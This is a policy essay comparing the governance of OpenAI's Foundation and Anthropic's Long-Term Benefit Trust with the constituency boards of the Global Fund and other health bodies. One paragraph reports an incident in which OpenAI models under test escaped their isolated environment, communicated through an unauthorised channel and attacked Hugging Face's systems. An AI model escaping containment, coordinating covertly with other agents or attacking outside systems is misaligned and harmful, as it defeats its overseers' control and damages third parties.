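# Who speaks for humanity when AI developers promise to benefit everyone: lessons from global health boards

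## What would it mean to speak for humanity about AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. The best known of these companies each have a benefit mission, a stated purpose of making AI good for all of humanity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gives the mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, restates a charter to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Google DeepMind says "we're working to ensure AI benefits everyone".

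OpenAI still promises to benefit humanity, but the wording of its mission statement has changed. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) traced the wording through the company's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" and removed the mention of safety.

Nobody elected the people who make these promises, and some of them say so. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs".

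Altman had said that the world should accept some bad things happening for the sake of the technology's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, goes further, arguing that nobody voted for the attempt to build AGI and nobody would. The claim that nobody would is a guess about eight billion people. The polling that Austin cites covers only Americans, of whom 57% want immediate federal regulation and 63% want a pause in AI development and data centre construction. If the US Congress enacted both measures, the companies would be answerable to about one person in twenty-five on Earth, and no more answerable to everyone else than they are now.

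Whoever decides what "benefit" means for all of humanity is, to that extent, speaking for humanity. A vaccine maker can benefit children without claiming to represent them because nearly everyone agrees that not catching measles is a benefit. People agree much less about what AI should do for them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic's governance gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about it.

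### Two decisions inside one promise

The promise covers two decisions that are easy to run together: what AI systems aim at, and who gets the gains.

Developers settle some choices about aims in a behaviour document, a written account of how their models should act. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is one example. Anyone may copy and reuse its text for any purpose without asking, but this doesn't give people outside the company a say in the next version. Other choices about aims never reach such a document because they look technical. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis. Its developers can tune it to raise fewer false alarms or to miss fewer real cases, but past a certain point they have to trade one against the other. A clinic with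 plenty of follow-up tests might accept a number of false alarms that would overwhelm a clinic with few. No setting is neutral, and the people who choose it mostly work in rich countries.

The second decision is about money, access and capability. Altman and Pachocki want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and to see the economic gains widely shared. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations" (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it would decide which populations to pay.

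Different people could control AI's aims and the distribution of its gains. Governments could tax AI companies heavily and send the proceeds to every household in the world, while the companies still wrote the behaviour documents alone. Or a world assembly could write those documents while all the profit went to shareholders. The two decisions also differ in who has the best claim to take part. It matters most to hear about aims from people whose values and circumstances differ from the developers', while the poorest have the most at stake in how the gains are shared, whatever their values are.

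### Voice, vote and standing

Having "a say" can mean at least three things, and a block of flats can illustrate them. The owners' committee wants to replace the lift, which will put it out of use for six weeks. The committee invites comments, and a tenant on the sixth floor who uses a wheelchair writes that she would be stuck at home. She has had a voice, meaning a chance to be heard before the decision, but she has no power over the outcome and the committee can go ahead anyway.

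The owners then vote. A vote is a share in the decision, and somebody has to count it. She has no vote because she is a tenant. If she owned her flat she would have one, but nineteen neighbours could still outvote her.

Now suppose the building's rules allow any disabled resident to halt building work until an independent surveyor has reviewed it. That gives her standing, which is a recognised right to take part in a decision, block it or have it reviewed. A vote is one form of standing. She has no vote here, but her right to halt the work protects her better than one vote in twenty would. Legal standing is narrower and means the right to bring a case to court.

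Now suppose a single wealthy owner is paying for nearly the whole lift and will withdraw the money if the vote goes against him. The other owners still have all their votes, but the wealthy owner gets the lift he wants.

AI companies mostly offer the wider public voice or something short of it. Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. A yearly report can supply one, but learning what the company did gives readers no way to change what it does next.

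### Three grounds for representing other people

Eight billion people cannot all meet, so nearly any scheme for giving humanity a say involves a few people acting for the rest. Political theorists have long argued over what entitles those few to do so. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point, and three of the grounds Pitkin examined recur in arguments about AI.

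The most familiar basis for speaking for people is that they chose their representative. A member of parliament can point to an election, and an ambassador to a government that made the appointment. But the value of that choice depends on the process behind it. An ambassador from a dictatorship may be properly appointed and still speak for very few of the country's citizens.

The public's power to remove a representative is a separate ground for saying that the representative speaks for them, because someone who expects to face the voters again has a reason to keep listening after taking office. Markets offer a rough version of this, since unhappy customers can leave, but most of the people AI affects are not customers. Anthropic made this point about itself when it explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. It said that customers, workers and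 suppliers can bargain with a company over the effects of its actions, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for the costs it bears or pay for the benefits it receives. The trust does not rest on public choice or removal either, since the company's board picked the first trustees and the trustees elect their successors.

Another basis for speaking for people is resembling them. A jury has authority partly because its members are ordinary people like the accused, and a citizens' assembly drawn by lottery rests on the same idea. But it is hard to decide which similarities count. A Malawian economist with a foreign doctorate shares a nationality with a Malawian tobacco farmer and perhaps little else that bears on AI. Resemblance also gives a community no control over its representative, who can be just like its members and still ignore them. Campaign groups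 face both problems when they speak for the poor. Ooms and Hammonds (2016), in *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*, quote a warning from the political scientists Tallberg and Uhlin that well-funded organisations tend to crowd out marginalised groups from developing countries.

The three grounds can conflict, so whoever designs an institution has to decide which to favor over the others. Members picked by lottery resemble the population well, but the population can't remove them. Voters can choose and remove an elected government, though its cabinet is often made up of wealthy men who don't resemble them. The heads of the AI companies don't resemble humanity at large, which neither chose them nor can remove them.

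### People affected by a decision

The complaint that nobody elected these executives rests on what theorists call the principle of affected interests, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. National democracy does not guarantee this. If a model built in California changes the value of work in Nairobi, then by this principle Kenyans should have a say in decisions about it, even though they cannot vote in California.

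The standard objection to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is that it would include too many people. In Robert Nozick's best-known example, from 1974, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all of their lives, yet nobody thinks all five should vote on it. Robert Goodin, who is sympathetic to the principle, concluded in 2007 that it would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Nobody can tell who a decision will affect until the options are set, and choosing the options is itself a decision that affects people.

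Defenders of the principle that everyone affected should have a say have narrowed it in several ways. Some would give more say to people with more at stake, so that someone who could lose a livelihood counts for more than someone facing a small inconvenience. Others replace "affected" with "subjected" and give a say only to those whom a rule binds. This second version suits states better than AI companies, which bind hardly anyone by law but affect a great many people. A simpler answer to Nozick's example is that some decisions belong to one person by right, however much others care about them, and a company might claim the same right over its products.

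This objection is hard for these companies to make. Anthropic justified its unusual governance by predicting that AI may create "unprecedentedly large externalities", meaning effects on people who never agreed to the transaction, ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity itself. A firm that expects to affect everyone, and names everyone as its beneficiary, has already accepted most of the principle's premises. The objection is still right about proportion, since a chatbot's tone does not need a world vote. Voice may be enough for most decisions, with votes or standing for those that could do serious and lasting harm or that divide up very large sums.

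### Non-Western, low-income and Global South

Writers who ask for wider participation usually describe the missing people as non-Western, low-income or from the Global South, often as if these labels were interchangeable. "Non-Western" refers to culture and history, while "low-income" refers to money. "Global South" is a loose political term for the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that colonial powers once ruled or dominated, along with others that align themselves politically with them.

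The labels "non-Western", "Global South" and "low-income" cover different sets of countries. Japan is non-Western but rich, and is rarely counted as part of the Global South. China is non-Western and far from low-income, and Anthony and colleagues count it as part of the Global South. They also note that China and India were the only Global South countries on one list of the ten economies with the most AI start-ups. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are among the richest countries per person, yet they belong to the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations. Malawi fits all three labels, and is the only one of these countries that would be included if only low-income countries were invited.

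Who gets a seat therefore depends on the label. A place for "non-Western values" on a body that reviews model behaviour could properly go to a Japanese philosopher. But a place for the Global South on a body that distributes money could go to an official from China, which builds its own frontier models, and that would not help Malawi. Labels for countries also leave out marginalised groups in rich countries who face the same harms, so Anthony and colleagues prefer "Global Majority" when they write about people. They cite commercial algorithms in US healthcare whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

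### Why global health is a useful comparison

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, raises money mostly from rich governments and spends it fighting those diseases in poorer countries. Donors fill half of the country seats on its board, and countries that receive or could receive the money fill the other half.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, was founded in 2000 and helps lower-income countries buy and deliver vaccines. Some of those countries' governments sit on its board, alongside donors, vaccine makers and United Nations agencies.

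The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations' health agency, and each of its 194 member states has one vote in its assembly. In 1946, its founders defined its purpose as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health".

The Global Fund's purpose is as universal as any the AI companies have written. Its money comes largely from people who do not depend on the services it buys, much as investors and customers in rich countries pay for frontier AI. The people with most at stake have had little power over either the Fund or the companies. Ooms and Hammonds observe that the Global Fund cannot order a government to do anything, but a poor country that ignores its policies forfeits a great deal of money. Similarly, a country would be free to turn down the leading AI models but would lose a great deal by doing so.

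Health bodies that represent the whole world have also had to decide what equality means. WHO gives each country one vote. Ooms and Hammonds calculate that one vote for 11 million Belgians and one for 316 million Americans gives each Belgian about thirty times the weight of each American. At the Global Fund, where groups of countries share a seat, they put the widest gap among their four sample countries at about four to one, between Belgium and Nigeria. That figure depends on dividing each shared vote by the population of all the countries sharing it. If each country instead gets an equal share of its group's vote, which is how their own calculation begins, Belgium holds a fifth of a vote and Nigeria, with 17 times the people, holds a twenty-second. Each Belgian then has more than seventy times the weight of each Nigerian. Ooms and Hammonds call the exercise purely mathematical, "with little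 political meaning", and put more weight on whether a body can carry out what its members decide. They argue that two or three large donors could stop the Global Fund from widening its mandate simply by warning that they would stop paying.

The comparison between global health boards and AI companies is weakest on funders' motives. Governments that give to the Global Fund do not expect the money back, and they joined a body set up to spend it on others. Investors in an AI company expect a return, and in an ordinary US company, as Anthropic points out, only stockholders may elect, remove or sue the directors. Recipient countries won seats in institutions that existed to serve them, but people who want a comparable seat at an AI company are asking its owners to give up power over a business.

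## Who decides what benefits humanity inside OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have already moved some power away from their investors. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Investors have still kept funding both companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. But neither company has given the public the power to choose directors. The people who now hold that power were chosen by the company or by one another.

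### OpenAI's charity and its company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the world's most powerful technology must develop in a way that "reflects the world's collective interests".

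The Foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. Those directors oversee Sam Altman and the other executives, who decide what to build and when to release it. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create new shares whose holders could vote for directors. The Foundation's directors pick their own successors.

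The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, formally supervises the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI had promised to add a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026 and appointed Christiano on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' audit from the first anniversary of the restructuring, counts this as the bare minimum. That seems fair, because a majority of eleven is six. Even if Kolter and Christiano agreed to remove a company director, they would need the votes of four colleagues who sit on the company's board themselves.

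One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. A wholly separate charity board would depend on the company for its information.

The Foundation's money is a subtler problem. By December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and most of that wealth is its stake in the company. As Taylor points out, the company's success raises the value of the stake, which lets the Foundation give more away. A director who cares only about the charity could therefore sincerely want the company to grow as fast as possible.

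### The power to delay a release

OpenAI's strongest internal check is the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also testified that nobody at the company had objected. The two formal delays are significant because OpenAI competes on release dates. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging, though OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee intervened.

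A security incident in the summer of 2026 reflects less well on the committee. OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents had been exchanging messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

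A veto over releases did not help, because the attack came from a test inside the company. The committee's remit also covers development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On other issues, they can weigh both. OpenAI has not published how it decides which issues concern safety and security, but the price of a subscription in Lagos and most choices about which values a model should follow are unlikely to qualify. The safety and security committee exists to prevent disasters and has little control over what goals AI serves in ordinary use or who benefits from it.

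### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI made most of these commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the United States, a state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI is headquartered in California and legally registered in Delaware, so it needed both attorneys general not to object to the restructuring. They asked for largely the same concessions.

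The California Attorney General (2025) signed a 28-clause memorandum with OpenAI "on behalf of the People of the State of California". Clause 6 describes the nonprofit as holding "charitable assets in California, which benefit the People of California", but does not specify where the Foundation must spend them. The next sentence requires the board to pursue the charity's purpose as defined in its founding document, which is still to benefit humanity. Clause 6 would therefore not stop the Foundation from spending its money outside California. Not For Private Gain summarises the clause as a commitment to hold the assets "for the benefit of Californians", which is stronger than the actual wording and would be an odd duty for a charity devoted to all of humanity.

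Other parts of the memorandum show more clearly that the attorney general was bargaining for California, as an elected state official would be expected to. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs, tax revenue and the company's "home state".

The attorney general mostly gained information. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and it pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review the plan. But an attorney general who disliked the plan could not veto it and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

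The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and none had appeared when Not For Private Gain checked in September.

Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the agreement if both consent in writing, and nobody else has to agree.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

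Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus for its listing, explains that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the company's mission, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That last group could include almost anyone on Earth.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors but carries no right to profits. The trustees own no Anthropic stock either, according to Anthropic (2026), so the Trust, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, does not gain financially when the company does.

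The Trust has five seats for trustees, who elect their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose directors and offer advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they disliked a passage in the document that governs how Claude behaves, they could not remove it, but could only tell the company or look for directors who agreed with them.

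The Trust's four seats are a majority of the board, but on 7 October 2026 one of them had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For five months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if all three had agreed.

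The listing changed who controls the remaining three seats. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and a group of investors elected one. Now a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to choose all three. Everyone who bought shares on the stock market splits the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned these buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a general vote.

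The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trust's share does not expire, so its relative power should grow as founders leave.

It is less clear whether the Trust would keep its powers in a dispute with the founders. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is well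 protected against Amazon but much less protected against the people who run Anthropic.

### The directors and trustees

The table lists the people on these bodies in October 2026. "Country" means where the organisation each person works for or is best known for is based, which is not always where the person was born.

| Body | Person | Work | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | United States |
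| Anthropic's Trust | Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | United States |
| Anthropic's Trust | Ben Bernanke | Economist, former head of the US central bank | United States |
| Anthropic's Trust | Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard | United States |
| Anthropic's board, elected by the Trust | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | United States |
| Anthropic's board, elected by the Trust | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | United States |
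| Anthropic's board, elected by the Trust | Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | Switzerland |
| Anthropic's board, other seats | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | United States |
| Anthropic's board, other seats | Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | United States |
| Anthropic's board, other seats | Yasmin Razavi | Technology investor | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Bret Taylor (chair) | Software executive | United States |
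| OpenAI's Foundation | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | United States |
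| OpenAI's Foundation | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation | David Vélez | Head of the digital bank Nubank | Brazil |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation only | Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | United States |
| OpenAI's Foundation only | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | United States |

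Nineteen of the 21 made their names at American organisations. The list looks more international by birthplace, since Ogunlesi was born in Nigeria and Vélez in Colombia, but no public body in either country nominated them or can recall them. Vélez also runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to feature on OpenAI's website.

Global health is surprisingly well represented on the two companies' governing bodies. Shah's organisation works with health ministries in poor countries, Narasimhan runs a drug company, and the foundation that Desmond-Hellmann once led has seats on the boards of the Global Fund and Gavi. The companies almost certainly know that recipient countries also sit on such boards, yet they recruited people from global health without adopting the way its boards choose members.

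The pool is also small. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the five original trustees at Anthropic.

### Who can go to court over a broken mission

If OpenAI or Anthropic dropped its mission and simply maximised profit, the people it had promised to benefit probably could not sue to stop it. In the United States, a charity's intended beneficiaries usually cannot sue to enforce its purpose. The attorney general does it for them, because otherwise a charity might face a lawsuit from anyone it meant to help. Courts sometimes make an exception for a small and clearly defined group, such as the residents of a charity's nursing home. This exception is harder to claim the more people a charity promises to benefit, so it is very unlikely to cover all of humanity.

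Elon Musk took OpenAI to court by another route. He co-founded it and gave it tens of millions of dollars, then sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave the money. His case rested on his donations and the assurances he claimed to have received in return. A schoolteacher in Jakarta has no donations or assurances to sue over, however badly OpenAI treats its mission. When *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in 2026, she could learn of the two delayed releases from Kolter's testimony, but she had to rely on Musk's lawsuit for that information.

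Attorneys general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. Anyone may ask, wherever they live, but the official decides.

Delaware law lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors who fail to balance its mission against profit, if the stockholders own at least 2% of the company or, when it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, which made a 2% stake worth about $19 billion. After the listing, about 22,500 shares would be enough at the first week's closing price of $88.91. Winning would still be hard, because Delaware courts generally accept a balancing decision that informed directors with no personal interest in it could reasonably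 make.

People without shares cannot bring such a case. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's directors have to weigh a Kenyan farmer's interests, but the farmer has no right to make them do so. The farmer cannot use the Trust to do this either, because only the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement.

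The right to sue Anthropic over how it interprets "benefit" depends on owning stock, not on nationality, so an Indonesian with $2 million of its stock could sue even though a Californian with none could not. But Californians elect the attorney general who supervises OpenAI's charity, and can vote for someone else if the office does nothing. They make up about one in 200 of the people OpenAI promises to benefit. Kenyans can sue AI companies at home for particular injuries, and Kenyan courts have let former content moderators bring cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Those cases concern what a company did to its workers, and would not let anyone challenge how it interprets "benefit".

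### The case for trustees whom the company appoints

If a company discovers days before releasing a new model that it is good at attacking power grids, somebody has to decide whether to hold it back, using technical evidence that the company cannot safely publish. A handful of trusted experts can meet that afternoon, while an assembly of 194 countries would need longer just to agree on an agenda. Some of those countries might also want the model for their own cyberattacks.

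Letting states fill the seats would be a serious worry even without an emergency, because a ministry that jails journalists could then have a say in what a chatbot tells people about press freedom. A trustee in Boston can ignore that ministry, and trustees with no shares can also ignore pressure from investors to go ahead with a release. Defenders of trustee oversight can fairly add that it already exists and has delayed releases, while a world assembly for AI exists only in proposals.

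I would accept that argument for emergencies, but it is much less convincing for deciding who the trustees should be or what "benefit" means. Neither decision is urgent, and the companies have not been quick about them. Anthropic took a year to find its first trustees and left a board seat empty for at least five months. Either period was long enough to consult outsiders.

The experts' knowledge is also narrower than the argument needs. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields from which the company wants trustees, yet none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Shah knows far more than most technology executives about what clinics in poor countries need. But if he misjudges those needs, the patients cannot replace him, and only his fellow trustees can decline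 to renew his term.

Independence from investors failed its best-known test. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full legal power over the company to fire Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. This was one episode, and the board explained itself poorly, but it showed that directors with full legal authority can still lose if staff and investors threaten to leave.

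Anthropic's trustees have better legal protection from outside investors than from the company. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $21 billion at that first week's closing price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. In August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without owning shares.

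The worry about repressive governments is the strongest objection, but it applies to giving seats to governments, not to the public. These bodies also have ties to Washington. Fontaine once advised a US senator on foreign policy, Stubbs advises the US government on national security, and Nakasone ran its largest spy agency. These ties don't mean that they take orders from the US government, but people in Jakarta or Nairobi may reasonably doubt that a board with such members is independent of it.

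Anthropic's Trust still had a vacant seat when the company filed its prospectus. The selection rules Anthropic has disclosed require only that a majority of the trustees agree and that a board committee receive advance notice, so the four trustees could choose someone nominated by people in Kenya or Indonesia.

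## How do global health boards give seats to recipient countries and affected people?

Countries that receive money from the Global Fund choose their own representatives on its board, as do people living with the diseases it fights. They do this through constituency seats, each shared by a group of countries or organisations that chooses the person who fills it. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's charity choose their own successors.

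The by-laws of the Global Fund (2022) create 20 voting seats with one vote each, in two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for governments that give money, one for private foundations and one for companies. The other group is for implementers, the Fund's word for the countries and groups that receive and use its money. Seven of the implementer seats go to developing countries: one for each of WHO's six regions and a second for Africa. Two more go to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), one for those in developed countries and one for those in developing countries. The tenth is for an NGO representative who has HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

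The Global Fund's *Board* page listed these members in December 2026:

| Donor group | Member's work | Implementer group | Member's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State Department official | Eastern and Southern Africa | Deputy health minister, South Africa |
| United Kingdom | Diplomat in Geneva | West and Central Africa | Health minister, Nigeria |
| France | Ambassador for global health | South East Asia | Top health ministry official, Maldives |
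| Germany | Development ministry official | Eastern Mediterranean | Head of a hospital department, Tunisia |
| Japan and South Korea | Japanese foreign ministry official | Eastern Europe and Central Asia | Manager at an international health non-profit |
| Canada, Switzerland and Australia | Canadian foreign ministry official | Latin America and Caribbean | Independent health consultant |
| European Commission, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain | Commission official | Western Pacific | Health manager at a theatre company in Vanuatu |
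| Point Seven, which includes Sweden and Denmark | Swedish foreign ministry, former minister | Developing-country NGOs | Malaysian AIDS Council |
| Private foundations | Gates Foundation director | Developed-country NGOs | Adviser at a children's AIDS charity |
| Private sector | Head of Goodbye Malaria, an anti-malaria group | Communities | Health lead at a trans equality group, South Africa |

All eight donor seats went to serving officials, but only three of the seven developing-country seats went to people from health ministries. Filling seats from outside the ministries may sometimes help patients, since someone who runs a health programme in Vanuatu probably sees more patients than a minister does. But a consultant can't promise anything on behalf of Caribbean governments, whereas the American member speaks for a government that can promise money.

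Eight more people attend without a vote. They include the chair and vice-chair, the Fund's executive director, and representatives of WHO, the World Bank and UNAIDS, the United Nations' joint programme on AIDS. Everyone else can comment on the Fund's strategy through the Partnership Forum, a continuing consultation for patients, charities, companies and governments. In the terms used earlier, the Forum gives people a voice but not a vote, since only the holders of the 20 seats can vote.

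A donor government can gain a share of a vote on the Global Fund's board by giving more money, but a region does not gain one when its epidemic gets worse. A 2017 decision recorded in the Fund's *Board Decisions* lets donor governments without a voting seat share a non-voting one if each has pledged at least $10 million in the current funding cycle. Qatar now holds that seat. The donor group also had to write rules giving a new donor a place in a voting constituency once it had given more than a set amount in two consecutive funding rounds.

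### How 22 countries share a seat

Each constituency designs its own selection process, within any minimum standards the board sets. Members normally serve for two years. The EECA Constituency's *Operating Policies and Procedures* (2022) describe how 22 governments in Eastern Europe and Central Asia make their selection.

Each government first sends a delegate to the constituency, who needs the backing of the health ministry, the foreign ministry or the country coordinating mechanism (a national committee that oversees Global Fund grants and usually includes charities and patients). A second delegate from civil society may also attend, but each country has only one vote. The government's delegate casts it unless he or she is absent and hands it over.

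The delegates then elect an alternate, who stands in when the board member is away. Candidates must have belonged to the constituency for at least a year and attended its meetings regularly. After two years the alternate becomes the board member, unless the other countries object, and the delegates elect a new alternate. Each member therefore has two years to learn the job first, which matters because the board deals with around twenty subjects at a meeting. The two posts are meant to rotate between Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

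Small working groups on strategy, finance and ethics review the papers and draft talking points before the board meets. The member must consult the other countries on key issues. The countries try to reach a consensus and take a majority vote if they can't. Suppose the board is considering a cut in grants to middle-income countries, and 12 of the constituency's 22 countries oppose it. The constituency's single vote then goes against the cut, and the board's count doesn't record that the other ten disagreed.

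It is less clear that the member has to follow the majority. One clause calls the delegates' decisions "binding for work with other Global Fund Board Members", but it does not set out what happens to a member who votes against them. The Fund's own by-laws also require members to act in the best interests of the Fund, subject to their role as representatives of their constituencies.

The EECA rules on removing board members conflict. One clause explains how to replace a member whose own ministry recalls them, but a later clause forbids governments to withdraw or replace a member the constituency has elected, on the grounds that the member now represents the whole region. The fixed term is probably a more dependable check on members than removal.

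Language and money can also make it harder to take part. The constituency works in English and strongly recommends fluency, which is a hurdle in a region where many officials share Russian instead. Its support office pays for government delegates to attend meetings, but for civil society delegates only when it has money left.

The Global Fund's two African constituencies have their own rules, described in *Sub-Saharan African Delegations to the Global Fund Board Introduce Major Reforms*, an article by Aidspan, an independent watchdog of the Fund. Representatives serve two years and must then wait two years before they can return. The member and the alternate must come from different parts of the region. The reforms also called for procedures to evaluate representatives and deal with weak performance, and for consultation before every board and committee meeting, in person where possible.

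### Four votes are enough to block

The board tries to decide everything by consensus. If it can't, any voting member may call a vote, and a motion then needs two thirds of the members present in the donor group and two thirds of those present in the implementer group. This requirement that both groups approve is called a double majority.

When all ten members of a group attend, seven must agree to reach two thirds, so four can block. Both numbers fall when members are absent. More than half of each group, or at least six members, must attend for the board to do business.

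| Members of the group present | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

Because the by-laws count the members present and not the votes cast, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

The outcome of a vote can depend on which group the opponents belong to. A motion with 16 supporters out of 20 fails if all four opponents are in the same group, while one with 14 supporters passes if the six opponents are split evenly between the groups.

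No government can block a decision alone, however much it pays. To block one, the United States needs three allies in the donor group, and the two members representing African governments need two allies among the implementers. The three members from NGOs and affected communities need one ally, unless at least two other implementers are absent. The seven developing-country members can carry the implementer group without these three if they all vote together, so people living with the diseases can vote on a decision but cannot block it by themselves.

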